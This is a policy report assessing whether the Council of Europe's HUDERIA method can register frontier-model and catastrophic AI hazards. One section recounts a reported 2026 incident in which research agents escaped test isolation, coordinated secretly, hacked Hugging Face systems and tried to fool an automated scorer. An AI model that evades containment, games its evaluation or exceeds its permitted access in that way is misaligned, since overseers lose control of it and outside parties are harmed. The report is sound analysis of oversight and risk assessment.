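# HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and whether it can register catastrophic hazards

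## What HUDERIA is and what legal force it has

HUDERIA is a method for assessing what an artificial intelligence system may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, publishes it as voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies. An assessor describes the system and its setting, lists the harms it could do, rates the severity and probability of each, and plans a response. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the consolidated edition of its texts, gives examples that include a tool that ranks job applicants, a town police force's crime-prediction software and a surgical robot. A model that can do thousands of different things, some of them very dangerous, is harder to assess this way. This report examines whether an assessor who follows HUDERIA could notice that a frontier model might cause a catastrophe.

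The question depends on three terms that do not appear in the HUDERIA Methodology, the general part of the guidance. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. It has no single intended use, and may draft letters, write software and answer questions about viruses. A systemic hazard is a source of harm to institutions or society as a whole, often through many uses or many systems together, as when courts, newsrooms and ministries all depend on a few models that share the same faults. A catastrophic hazard is a source of possible mass death or lasting, society-wide loss, usually of low or unknown probability. Some hazards are both systemic and catastrophic, but one user who gets a model's help in making a pathogen could cause a catastrophe even if no institution relies on that model.

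The EU's AI Act uses a similar phrase, "systemic risk", with a different meaning, to mark a class of general-purpose models. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the class covers models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The HUDERIA Methodology has no such threshold, and whether a model deserves close attention depends on what the assessor finds out about it.

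### The Council of Europe and its treaty

The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, is older than the European Union and separate from it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Its members include all 27 EU states, the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. Its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, consists of the members' foreign ministers, though their deputies do most of the work.

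In May 2024 the ministers adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, known for short as the Framework Convention. HUDERIA was developed alongside this treaty. The 46 members had negotiated it for two years with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Its duties fall on the states that join it and on the EU, and affect companies only through the actions of those parties. Each party must take legislative or other measures so that activities across the life of an AI system respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must match the severity and probability of the harm, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. The Convention also sets out principles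 (human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability), requires remedies for people whose rights a system has violated, and has an article on democratic processes.

Article 16, the only article in the Convention's Chapter V, sets the baseline for risk management. Parties must adopt or keep measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of the severity and probability of its impacts. Where appropriate, they must also include the views of people whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use and after significant changes. The measures must continue throughout the system's life and include monitoring and written records. Parties must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium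 or a ban. Each party chooses its own method. Article 16 does not list hazards, catastrophic or otherwise, or set a level of risk above which development must stop.

Article 3 considerably narrows the Convention's scope. The Convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These are large exclusions for frontier models, because military and intelligence uses are among the more obvious routes to catastrophe, and a developer may use a model internally well before anyone outside the company can. The wording leaves room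 to argue over whether that internal use is research on an unavailable system or testing that could interfere with rights.

The Convention is less strict with private companies, which build most frontier models, than with public authorities. It applies in full to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. A party must also address risks from other private actors in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose, but it may choose between applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them directly and taking other appropriate measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists declarations of this choice from only three signatories. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". The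 remaining signatories can still declare a choice when they ratify.

### From the 2021 proposal to the COBRA Resources

Work on the method began before the treaty existed. The Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) sat from 2019 to 2021, and its Policy Development Group asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to turn an outline for an impact assessment into something people could use. The Institute's draft assurance framework, produced in September 2021, contains a numerical risk index that the later Methodology lacks.

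A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), then negotiated the Convention and took over the method. It worked in three tiers, from the top down: binding duties in the Convention, general guidance for parties, and a more concrete model. In slides for a July 2024 piloting programme, the Council of Europe (2024) described the model as "operationally feasible" and without legal force. The second tier became the HUDERIA Methodology, which CAI adopted on 28 November 2024 and the Committee of Ministers approved on 26 February 2025. The third is the HUDERIA Model, which CAI planned to write during 2025, according to the Council of Europe's report of the November 2024 plenary.

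CAI finished one part at its last plenary, from 3 to 5 November 2025, when it adopted the COBRA Resources (Council of Europe, *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting*, 2025). These are lists of questions, areas of concern and sectors that support the first element of an assessment. They are lettered A, B, C, E and F. CAI considered a Resource D but left it out, without ruling out adding one later.

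Council of Europe documents differ on whether the ministers approved these lists. The formal record of 25 February 2026, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), is a single sentence in which the Ministers' Deputies "took note" of the Resources. In the web announcement of the same date, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the Committee of Ministers "approved" them, and the consolidated edition of April 2026 also uses "approved". Taking note of a document ordinarily means acknowledging it without endorsing its contents, so the formal record is the weaker of the two and the one to rely on. Neither verb would make the lists binding, but the difference affects how much political weight a reader should give them. The consolidated edition also carries the usual disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' responsibility and do not necessarily reflect the organisation's official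 policy.

### What a voluntary method can and cannot require

In the consolidated edition, the Council of Europe calls HUDERIA "stand-alone, non-legally binding guidance". It is not an aid to interpreting the Convention, so a court or a government could not cite it to settle what Article 16 requires. Parties may adopt all of it, use parts of it, or use something else, provided that they meet the Chapter V baseline. The Council of Europe's report of CAI's eleventh plenary, held while the Methodology was still a draft, uses almost the same wording, which suggests that the wording mattered to the negotiating states.

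The preface to the COBRA Resources goes further than the Methodology did a year earlier. It adds that HUDERIA, despite its "facilitative role", is "not a means for implementing" the Convention, and that the materials in the Model are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards. This seems to conflict with the mandate of the committee now responsible for HUDERIA. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), the next part of the Model is due as a follow-up to the Methodology and "to support the implementation" of the Convention. The two positions are compatible if HUDERIA helps a state think about its duties but never counts as proof that the state has met them. That is probably the intended meaning, though the wording is imprecise.

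HUDERIA's separation from the Convention is useful for assessing catastrophic hazards, because the exclusions in Article 3 of the treaty do not limit who may use the method or on what. The Methodology has no exclusions of its own for defence, national security or research. A defence ministry could use it to assess a targeting system, and a company could use it to assess a model that it will never release. States that have not joined the Convention, including those that signed but never ratified, can use it on the same terms as parties.

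The drawback is that "following HUDERIA" can mean very different things. Users may change the order of the elements, apply only some of them, and choose how to combine the ratings. Two teams could assess the same model, one in a week and one in a year, and both could truthfully claim to have used the method. If a hazard goes unrecorded because a team skipped the relevant part, that reflects the team's choices and the weakness of voluntary guidance, but it is little evidence about the method's design. An assessor who applies every element in the suggested order and reads the text in good faith is a better test of the design.

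### The four elements

The Methodology starts with the context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. The assessor describes the system's purpose and setting, looks for conditions that make harm more likely, and maps possible impacts. COBRA ends with triage, in which the assessor decides whether the system needs further assessment, needs none, or should not go ahead. A stakeholder engagement process may follow, to gather the views of people the system could affect. In the risk and impact assessment, the assessor re-examines each impact and rates its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The mitigation plan then sets out measures to avoid or reduce the harms and, where appropriate, remedies for those who suffer them. The assessor repeats the process over the system's life as the system or its surroundings change.

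### Where the treaty and the method stand in December 2026

The Convention has not yet entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe (Thomas Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*), and so far it has only the EU's. The European Parliament voted on 11 March 2026 for the EU to join, by 455 to 101 with 74 abstentions (Sud.ua, *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*). The EU deposited its ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

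Twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU member state had signed in its own name. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026, and the Council of Europe's news page showed no further signature or ratification up to late November. The United States, where several of the leading frontier developers have their headquarters, signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, but has not ratified.

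CAI's successor is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), whose mandate runs from January 2026 to December 2027. It acts as the Convention's custodian until the treaty enters into force and the parties have their own conference, and it is also responsible for completing the HUDERIA Model. At its second plenary, from 21 to 23 October 2026, it adopted two further components, on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities, meeting an end-of-year deadline. The consolidated edition of April still marks both as "to be developed". The working groups on procurement and on interoperability (how HUDERIA fits with other frameworks) met in June, and the next plenary is due in April 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET*.

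| Part of HUDERIA | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Methodology, covering all four elements | CAI adopted it on 28 November 2024 |
| COBRA Resources A, B, C, E and F | CAI adopted them on 5 November 2025 |
| Guidance on the stakeholder engagement process | CDNET adopted it in October 2026 |
| Recommendations on roles and responsibilities | CDNET adopted them in October 2026 |
| Procurement guidelines | Due by 31 December 2027 |
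| Mapping report on interoperability clauses | Due by 31 December 2027 |
| Templates and workflow for documentation | Due by 31 December 2027 |

CDNET's work plan has a gap that matters for severe hazards. COBRA and stakeholder engagement now have supporting materials, but the risk and impact assessment and the mitigation plan have none. An assessor uses these two elements to decide how bad a harm would be and what to do about it. No item in the work plan is specifically for them, though the templates due in 2027 may partly cover them. In December 2026, an assessor has only the few pages of the Methodology for both.

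The plan also shows whom the committee expects to use the method. CDNET is to collect successful cases from the public sector and to study what users need, "especially for public sector AI". HUDERIA training went to health officials and professionals in September 2026 and to local and regional authorities from 18 European countries in November. Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* reports that at a 2025 session of EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, the speaker on HUDERIA stressed making it accessible to small companies and municipalities. COBRA first asks for a description of purpose and context. A town hall that buys a chatbot can describe what it is for, but the developer of the underlying model may be unable to.

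## Describing a general-purpose model when the method asks for a context

COBRA begins with preliminary scoping, the background research that the later steps draw on. The assessor records the system's purpose and main components, the contexts and domains of its intended use, how far humans will intervene, and what data it will process and learn from. The assessor also lists the people who could affect the system or be harmed by it, makes an initial survey of possible harms, and maps who is responsible for what over the system's life. The Council of Europe expects that a team will find much of this in its existing documents, such as a business case or a project charter. The team should include both technical specialists and people who know human rights law, security and the testing of AI.

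A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants could fill in each item from its project file. The developer of a frontier model could fill in each item too, but the answers would carry little information, because the model's purpose is to help with whatever users ask, its domains are all of them, and the people at risk are its users and anyone those users deal with. The wording allows such answers, since the Council of Europe writes of "contexts" and "area/domain(s)" in the plural. But they make the next step, the analysis of risk factors, difficult. Risk factors are features of a system or its surroundings that are associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. Examples include poor training data and operators who do not know the system's limits. If a model's setting is the whole economy, every risk factor is present somewhere, and the analysis no longer helps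 anyone decide which hazards need attention.

The EU ran into the same problem with its AI Act, which also relies on a system's intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, described the rise of models without an intended purpose and compared fitting them into the Act to pushing a square peg into a round hole.

### Questions written for systems with one job

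The COBRA Resources A, B and C break the analysis of risk factors into 34 questions, each with a short explanation: ten on the application context, 16 on design and development, and eight on deployment. The lists also contain 17 worked examples, all of systems with a single purpose, such as a surgical robot, a bank's tool for predicting defaults and a police force's crime-prediction system.

Under question A.1.1, the assessor considers whether the system's purpose gives it an important role in a field where its output could influence serious decisions, such as transport, social care, healthcare or education, which the Council of Europe names. For a frontier model the answer is yes in all four, though the developer may not know where or how much the model is used. The answer is also yes for the questions on vulnerable groups and on children (A.4.2 and A.4.3). Other questions have no clear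 answer. Under B.5.1, the assessor must judge whether the training data represent the people the system affects and suit its "intended use case, domain, function and purpose". Under B.6.4, the assessor checks for monitoring that would detect the system drifting from its purpose, which is hard to do when it has no specific purpose. C.7.1 concerns how close the system comes to decisions that affect people's rights. That depends on the use, since the same model may draft a birthday message in one office and recommend refusing a visa in another.

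A few questions suit a general-purpose model better than their wording suggests. B.2.1 concerns whether the design rests on validation methods that experts recognise for a similar purpose in the same sector. A frontier model has no sector, so strictly the answer is no. The Council of Europe treats a lack of precedent as a heightened risk factor and recommends compensating controls such as closer human oversight, independent expert review or a supervised pilot. That is reasonable advice for a frontier model, even if the assessor reaches it only because the model has no sector. Under B.1.1, the assessor compares the system with other ways of meeting the same need and considers the marginal risk of bringing AI into a setting. A developer could use this question to compare a new model with the one it replaces and assess how much danger the extra capability adds.

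### Foreseeable uses, capabilities or deployers

A developer who wants to give informative answers could list the model's foreseeable uses and run COBRA on each. This stays closest to the text, because a use such as medical advice or tutoring involves a particular sector and identifiable people. Answering 34 questions per use takes a lot of work, but choosing the uses is a bigger problem. An assessor will probably choose uses that are common or that the company advertises, whereas uses that could lead to a catastrophe are rare and unwanted by the company. A list of a model's fifty most common uses could cover nearly all its traffic and still omit a rare request for help with a pathogen.

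The 2021 proposal partly covered such cases. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), the Alan Turing Institute team's account of the proposal, required a project team to consider, for each group of rights, what harm could follow if things went wrong or if people used the system outside its intended purpose. A team that was unsure about a risk factor had to find out before going further, with help from experts and stakeholders where appropriate. Both instructions would make a developer look beyond the advertised uses. But they depend on a distinction between intended and unintended use, which a frontier model's developer makes in its terms of service, if anywhere.

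The developer could instead assess what the model is able to do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) gives two separate reasons for assessing a general-purpose model, which are to learn its capabilities and limitations and to forecast its wider effects on society. Capability tests do not require a known use. A developer can measure whether a model writes working attack software or gives sound advice on growing a virus before anybody has asked it to. But HUDERIA rates harms to people, which these tests do not measure, so the assessor would have to work out who might use the ability, against whom, past which safeguards, and how often. The report calls forecasting such effects a complex interdisciplinary challenge and warns that every evaluation has limits. For catastrophic hazards, this is still the best starting point of the three, since an assessor can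 find a dangerous ability without first guessing who will misuse it. It is also the approach for which the COBRA Resources give the least guidance.

The remaining option is to leave the assessment to deployers, the organisations that put the model to a particular use. A hospital or a benefits office can say what the system is for and whom it affects. Article 27 of the EU AI Act takes this approach, requiring certain deployers of certain high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before use. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that these deployers start from a description of their own processes and the system's intended purpose. The duty is narrow and, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), does not require an assessment for every cloud contract or model partnership.

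Deployers know their own context well but know little about the model. Anne L. Washington's *Fragile Foundations*, written for Bertelsmann Stiftung and based on expert interviews and a comparison of models, traces many problems to the models themselves as well as to the applications built on them. According to Computer Weekly, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has argued that upstream providers can best deal with many of the risks at the training stage. A town hall that deploys a chatbot cannot clean the model's training data, and it has no reason to find out whether the chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon. Sometimes there is no separate deployer to assess the hazards, such as when people use the developer's own chat service or when the developer runs the model only on its own computers.

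For these reasons the EU divides the work. Deployers do the rights assessment, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk across the Union under Article 55(1)(b), as *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) notes. In the April 2026 edition of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe asks the team to map roles and responsibilities but does not assign particular questions to the developer or the deployer. Most of the questions in Resource B concern things only the developer knows, such as how it built and tested the model, and most of those in Resource C concern how a particular organisation uses the model. A developer could therefore answer B once and pass the answers on, and each deployer could add A and C for its own case. The deployer would have to redo its part whenever the developer changed the model. *The Concentration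 of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* attaches the same condition to rights assessments. The part of the HUDERIA Model on roles and responsibilities would be the natural place for this arrangement.

In *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose that anyone who trains a model should have to state its purpose, such as medical care, and restrict its use to that purpose. Under a milder version in the 2021 proposal, if people could turn a system to uses on the EU's list of prohibited practices, the team should build in protections that confine it to the purpose for which they made it. Either rule would make every COBRA question answerable. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would also end the sale of general-purpose models as it exists today, which voluntary guidance cannot do.

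### The questions that reach frontier models

Several questions concern properties that frontier models have to an unusual degree. Three of them cover the scope of deployment. The assessor decides whether the system will affect local, national or global populations (A.3.1), how many people it will affect (A.3.2), and the longest period over which effects could last (A.3.3). All three direct the assessor to the areas of democracy and the rule of law. The largest example under A.3.2 is a government identity platform that affects more than 50 million people. The 2021 proposal used fixed bands, the highest of which was "over 1,000,000", so the newer examples give a better sense of very large systems. A developer of a widely sold model would choose the highest answer to each of the three questions.

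The first two questions limit what that answer means, because A.3.1 assumes a system "fully deployed as designed" and A.3.2 assumes one that "scales optimally". The assessor therefore counts the people a system reaches when the project succeeds. For an identity platform, that is close to the number of people a fault could harm, but for a frontier model the two numbers may be unrelated. A research model with a hundred users counts as tiny, yet one of those users, or the model itself, could harm millions of people who never used it.

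A.3.3 has no such assumption. It covers direct and indirect effects on people, communities and the environment, including effects that outlast the system's use, so it is the best place to record lasting, society-wide loss. Its long-term example is a modest one, a national migration agency that classifies visa and citizenship applications by risk. The 2021 proposal had time bands that ran to "cross-generational", meaning over 60 years. Under that proposal, a team should set up an oversight board representing the affected communities if its answers showed that a system could affect over 100,000 people for ten years or more and could also put rights, democracy or the rule of law at risk. The COBRA Resources have neither the time bands nor this trigger for an oversight board.

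Question B.6.2 covers systems whose workings are hard to explain, predict or verify, and the Council of Europe gives large language models as an example. It warns of unstable behaviour that developers may struggle to foresee or audit, and of greater danger where nobody has arranged for human intervention or for reversing the system's actions. The explanation uses "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between how intelligible a model is and what its sector requires. AI researchers use the word for a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and no question in the three lists concerns that possibility.

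B.6.7 comes closest to the general-purpose problem. The assessor considers whether people could repurpose the system in ways that raise new ethical, legal or regulatory concerns, and the explanation lists "scope creep, dual-use, capability escalation". Dual use means that the same ability can serve peaceful and harmful ends. The Council of Europe does not define capability escalation, but the phrase could cover a model that gains abilities after its first assessment, through further training or better tools. The explanation also links the potential for repurposing to design choices such as transferable models and open interfaces, which describes the frontier business well. When the purpose changes, the team should update or repeat the assessment. The one example is a face-recognition system built for logging in and later used to spot petty criminals at a concert. That system's use changes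 once, and the assessor can repeat the work then. New uses of a frontier model appear constantly and unannounced, so following the requirement literally would mean assessing without end.

C.5.1 covers systems with a high level of automation or "autonomy". The Council of Europe notes there that people may keep a nominal role while the system does the work, which creates an "illusory" sense of human oversight. This is very relevant to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. But the question is about the system's interactions with affected persons, and an agent that spends a week working on servers may not interact with anyone in that sense.

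Under C.6.1, the assessor must consider how malfunction, misuse and malicious application could each affect rights, democracy and the rule of law, and how far the team has identified these risks. Of the 34 questions, this is the one under which an assessor would most naturally write "a user could get help in making a biological weapon". The explanation focuses on lesser harms, namely loss of transparency and accountability and, for misuse at scale, disinformation. An assessor who already has weapons in mind could record them here, but nothing in the question or its explanation would prompt an assessor to think of them.

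### Dangers from the system, and the reply that the lists are open

The security question, B.4.1, is mainly about attacks on the AI system. The assessor considers what would motivate malicious actors to breach, corrupt or misuse the system, and what could follow from attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with training data) or theft of data through the model. Because the question includes misuse, it covers a criminal who uses a model against others, but it doesn't cover an AI system that attacks someone else's computers without being instructed to.

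No question covers testing for dangerous capabilities. The closest is B.6.3, which covers evaluation, verification and validation throughout the model's life, and the Council of Europe includes external peer review and independent expert evaluation among the safeguards. These checks are meant to catch errors, flaws and biases, which make a model worse at its task. A model that accurately designs a toxin has no error in this sense, so a team could run every check suggested under B.6.3, find nothing wrong, and never learn that the model had this ability.

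In the explanation to A.2.1, on existing law, the Council of Europe says that HUDERIA concerns only effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Obligations on "financial stability, medical safety or cybersecurity" stay with their own regulators, whose certificates can support a HUDERIA assessment but cannot replace it. This makes sense for a bank, which has a financial regulator, but less sense for a model that could disturb markets or break into networks without belonging to either sector, because there may be no sector regulator looking at it. The exclusion covers only obligations, so a careful assessor would still record the threat to the right to life from a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. However, an assessor in a hurry could read A.2.1 as permission to leave cybersecurity to someone else.

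A defender of HUDERIA could answer that developers can fill much of the gap by adding one question. The Council of Europe calls the lists "illustrative, non-exhaustive and open-ended", offers them to inspire customised approaches, and expects users to adapt them as technology and law change. A developer could add, without the committee's permission, "With its safeguards off, what could this model help a malicious person do that the person could not do otherwise?"

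HUDERIA therefore allows an assessor to consider dangerous capabilities. But a list of questions is useful mainly for raising matters its user would have missed, and these 34 questions will not bring up dangerous capabilities for a smaller developer that has never thought about them. A frontier developer with a team that tests for them does not need the reminder. The freedom to adapt the questions also covers deletion, so a company could drop B.6.7 as easily as add a question on pathogens. COBRA Resources E and F, which list areas of concern and sectors, offer a second chance to notice such hazards once the assessor starts mapping impacts.

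### The July 2026 incident

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a concrete case on which to try these questions. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main actor was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and some credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

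Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. No human had told them to. OpenAI names cheating, by looking for solutions online, as a primary driver. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's account is limited because OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information, and because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Even so, METR's and OpenAI's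 reports agree on the outline of events.

The middle column below is a guess at what a conscientious assessor would have written if they had gone through COBRA for this research model in June. The right-hand column comes from the two reports.

| COBRA item | Plausible entry in June 2026 | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (preliminary scoping) | Research, including tests of the model's ability to exploit software flaws | Hundreds of agents worked on cheating the test |
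| People at risk (preliminary scoping) | OpenAI's research staff | Hugging Face and some of its users |
| Reach and numbers (A.3.1, A.3.2) | Nobody outside the company | Agents entered the systems of other companies |
| Security (B.4.1) | Few outsiders can reach the model | The model was the attacker |
| Autonomy (C.5.1) | High, but without contact with affected persons | Agents coordinated an attack that no human directed |
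| Malfunction and misuse (C.6.1) | Staff use only, on isolated machines | The isolation failed |

The assessor would probably have written "none" under "deployment context". OpenAI (2026), in its first public notice on 21 July, described the event as a security incident "during model evaluation", and few people would call an evaluation a deployment. Entries showing no planned deployment and nobody at risk outside the building would have supported ending the assessment early, since HUDERIA lets a team stop when the impacts it has found are insignificant or unlikely.

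Some of this is hindsight. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, and its specialists, who knew far more than a HUDERIA assessor would, did not foresee what the agents would do. The harm was also small compared with the catastrophic hazards this report mainly concerns. The incident is better evidence of how an assessor would describe such a system than of how the method would handle a disaster.

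One item in the lists does describe the safeguard that failed. Under B.6.6, on human oversight, the Council of Europe suggests "built-in operational constraints preventing the system from autonomously exceeding its intended scope". An assessor who applied this to the research model would have had to examine the model's isolation and what would happen if it failed. But B.6.6 applies only to systems that take or substantially inform decisions with an impact on human rights. A model that solves software puzzles in a test environment does not appear to be such a system, so the assessor would most likely have skipped the item.

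HUDERIA's iterative review had a better chance of registering the hazard. The Council of Europe lists security vulnerabilities and events with "harmful or unintended consequences" among the changes that call for a review of earlier answers. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of those observations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as a failure to act on several warnings. A review in May would have had to remove the word "isolated" from the earlier answers. It is doubtful that a review would have taken place, because it depends on staff passing odd observations to the people responsible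 for the assessment, and OpenAI's own process failed at that step.

OpenAI's later experiments support HUDERIA's basic idea that a system's risk depends on its surroundings. When OpenAI reran the tests with the instructions and software used around the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The company had not applied those protections to its internal evaluations. The context that mattered was therefore the test environment, which a developer is unlikely to think of as a context.

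HUDERIA's wording would let a developer treat an internal evaluation as a use in its own right, because the Methodology does not exclude research. The purpose would be to measure dangerous abilities, and the setting would be the test network and everything connected to it. The people at risk would be anyone the agents could reach if the isolation failed, which in June 2026 would have included anyone with a computer on the internet.

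## How HUDERIA defines harm to democracy and the rule of law

After analysing the risk factors, a COBRA assessor maps the system's possible impacts by picking out the relevant areas of concern and describing what the system could do in each. COBRA Resource E lists 17 areas. The first fifteen cover particular rights, groups or interests, such as privacy, education, children and the environment. The last two are democracy (area 16) and the rule of law (area 17), the principle that laws bind everyone, including the state. Few rights assessments have anything like them. When a Council of Europe working group compared existing methods in 2021, it found only one with a question on democracy, a general one in a self-assessment list by an EU expert group.

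An assessor is more likely to record a systemic hazard in these two areas than anywhere else in HUDERIA. An assessor who looks only for wronged individuals may miss damage to a court or a parliament until it harms individuals, perhaps years later. Areas 16 and 17 can prevent this only if they cover more than the rights of individuals.

### What the two areas contain

For each area, the Council of Europe gives a description, examples of AI-related risks and a list of legal provisions that may be relevant. The description of democracy begins with individuals' rights to take part in public affairs, vote in free and fair elections, stand for office and have access to government services. The rest is mostly about political pluralism, which depends on freedom of expression, association and assembly, on independent media, on a range of parties and on trustworthy information.

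The examples under area 16 are harms that AI could do to citizens. A system could spread disinformation, manipulate people or intimidate them, at any level from local to global. Someone could also use algorithms to screen political candidates or suppress speech about public policy. Each example harms democracy by affecting people's opinions or their access to politics. A parliament's loss of the ability to check its government would be hard to place under this heading.

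That parliament fits better under area 17, which is more about institutions. The Council of Europe names the judiciary, the legislature, the executive, the legal profession and semi-independent bodies such as ombudsmen, data protection authorities and anti-corruption agencies. It then lists settings in which AI could do damage: the integrity of democratic institutions and processes (including the separation of powers and judicial independence), access to justice, and accountability mechanisms, including oversight of the executive.

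HUDERIA's suggested causes of the damage include a lack of transparency, too little human oversight, unintended consequences, harmful bias and cybersecurity threats. Most of these are faults in a system or in the way people run it. A system that works well can also damage an institution if people stop doing the work themselves. An assessor could record that as an unintended consequence, but would have to think of it unprompted.

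One instruction in the Methodology treats institutions as things that can themselves be harmed. It concerns the rule a team may set for combining its ratings. For human rights, the Council of Europe suggests that this rule take account of effects "on each affected person". For democracy and the rule of law, it suggests taking account of "the high scope and long-lasting effects on persons, institutions and society in general". Similarly, when an assessor estimates how long an impact will last, the thing affected can be an area of concern instead of a right. These passages allow an assessor to write "the courts" where the rest of the method leads one to write a number of people. However, they are short and optional, and the Council of Europe does not explain what a long-lasting effect on an institution would look like.

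### Article 5 of the Convention

Much of the wording of areas 16 and 17 follows Article 5 of the Framework Convention, on the integrity of democratic processes and respect for the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists Article 5 alongside Article 4, on human rights, under general obligations. The treaty therefore treats harm to democracy as a concern separate from human rights.

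Under the first paragraph of Article 5, parties must have measures that seek to prevent anyone from using AI systems to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. Under the second, they must seek to protect democratic processes during the life of AI systems, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Area 17 repeats much of the first paragraph, and area 16 much of the second.

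On a narrow reading, the first paragraph covers only people who set out to undermine an institution, which would exclude a justice ministry that buys a drafting tool to clear a backlog. On a broader reading, it also covers uses of AI that undermine an institution unintentionally. HUDERIA avoids this ambiguity because area 17 concerns risks that the use of AI "presents", whatever anybody intended. The voluntary guidance may therefore be wider than the treaty here.

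Neither text deals directly with the market power of AI companies. According to the Council of Europe, the Convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which the committee that prepared the ground for the treaty adopted in December 2021, had warned that growing concentration of economic power and data could undermine democratic processes. A developer whose model most ministries and newsrooms use could record its own dominance under area 16 or 17, but neither area includes an example that would prompt it to do so.

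### Human rights as stand-ins

The committee first planned to assess harm to democracy and the rule of law indirectly. The Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021), a provisional outline from May of that year, proposed using certain human rights as "proxies", or easier-to-observe stand-ins for what the assessor wants to know. For example, if a system interferes badly with freedom of assembly, the assessor can take this as a sign that it also harms democracy.

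The working group had found democracy and the rule of law hard to assess directly. It wrote that democracy is "not reducible" to a set of rights or rules, because it also has cultural, social and institutional dimensions. Many of its components have no clear measure. Rights are more concrete, and existing assessments already cover them, so using them as proxies would save companies from duplicate work. The group thought rights and institutions could be linked in two ways. Rights violations could be large enough to undermine institutions, or an institution could depend on a right so closely that it cannot work without it.

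The outline described the procedure in four stages:

1. Identify the technology or its possible applications.
2. Identify the rights connected with democracy or the rule of law, and break each into components.
3. Consider what the application could do to each right.
4. Choose indicators of that impact, adapted to the application.

The outline, for instance, divides freedom of thought into three rights: not to reveal one's thoughts, not to suffer a penalty for them and not to have them manipulated. Each right becomes a benchmark. An application that sends narrowly targeted messages to voters could fail the manipulation benchmark, and one that also reads emotions could fail the penalty benchmark. The group gave a similar analysis of face recognition at rallies. Even if the police never act on the recordings, people may stay away for fear of being identified, and democracy then loses some open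 discussion.

The group noticed a weakness in using effects on individual rights as a proxy for effects on democracy as a whole. It wrote that the two may differ considerably, and that small-scale violations could correspond to major threats to institutions. An assessor who sees a minor interference with a right would then report a minor harm, even where the institution is under serious threat.

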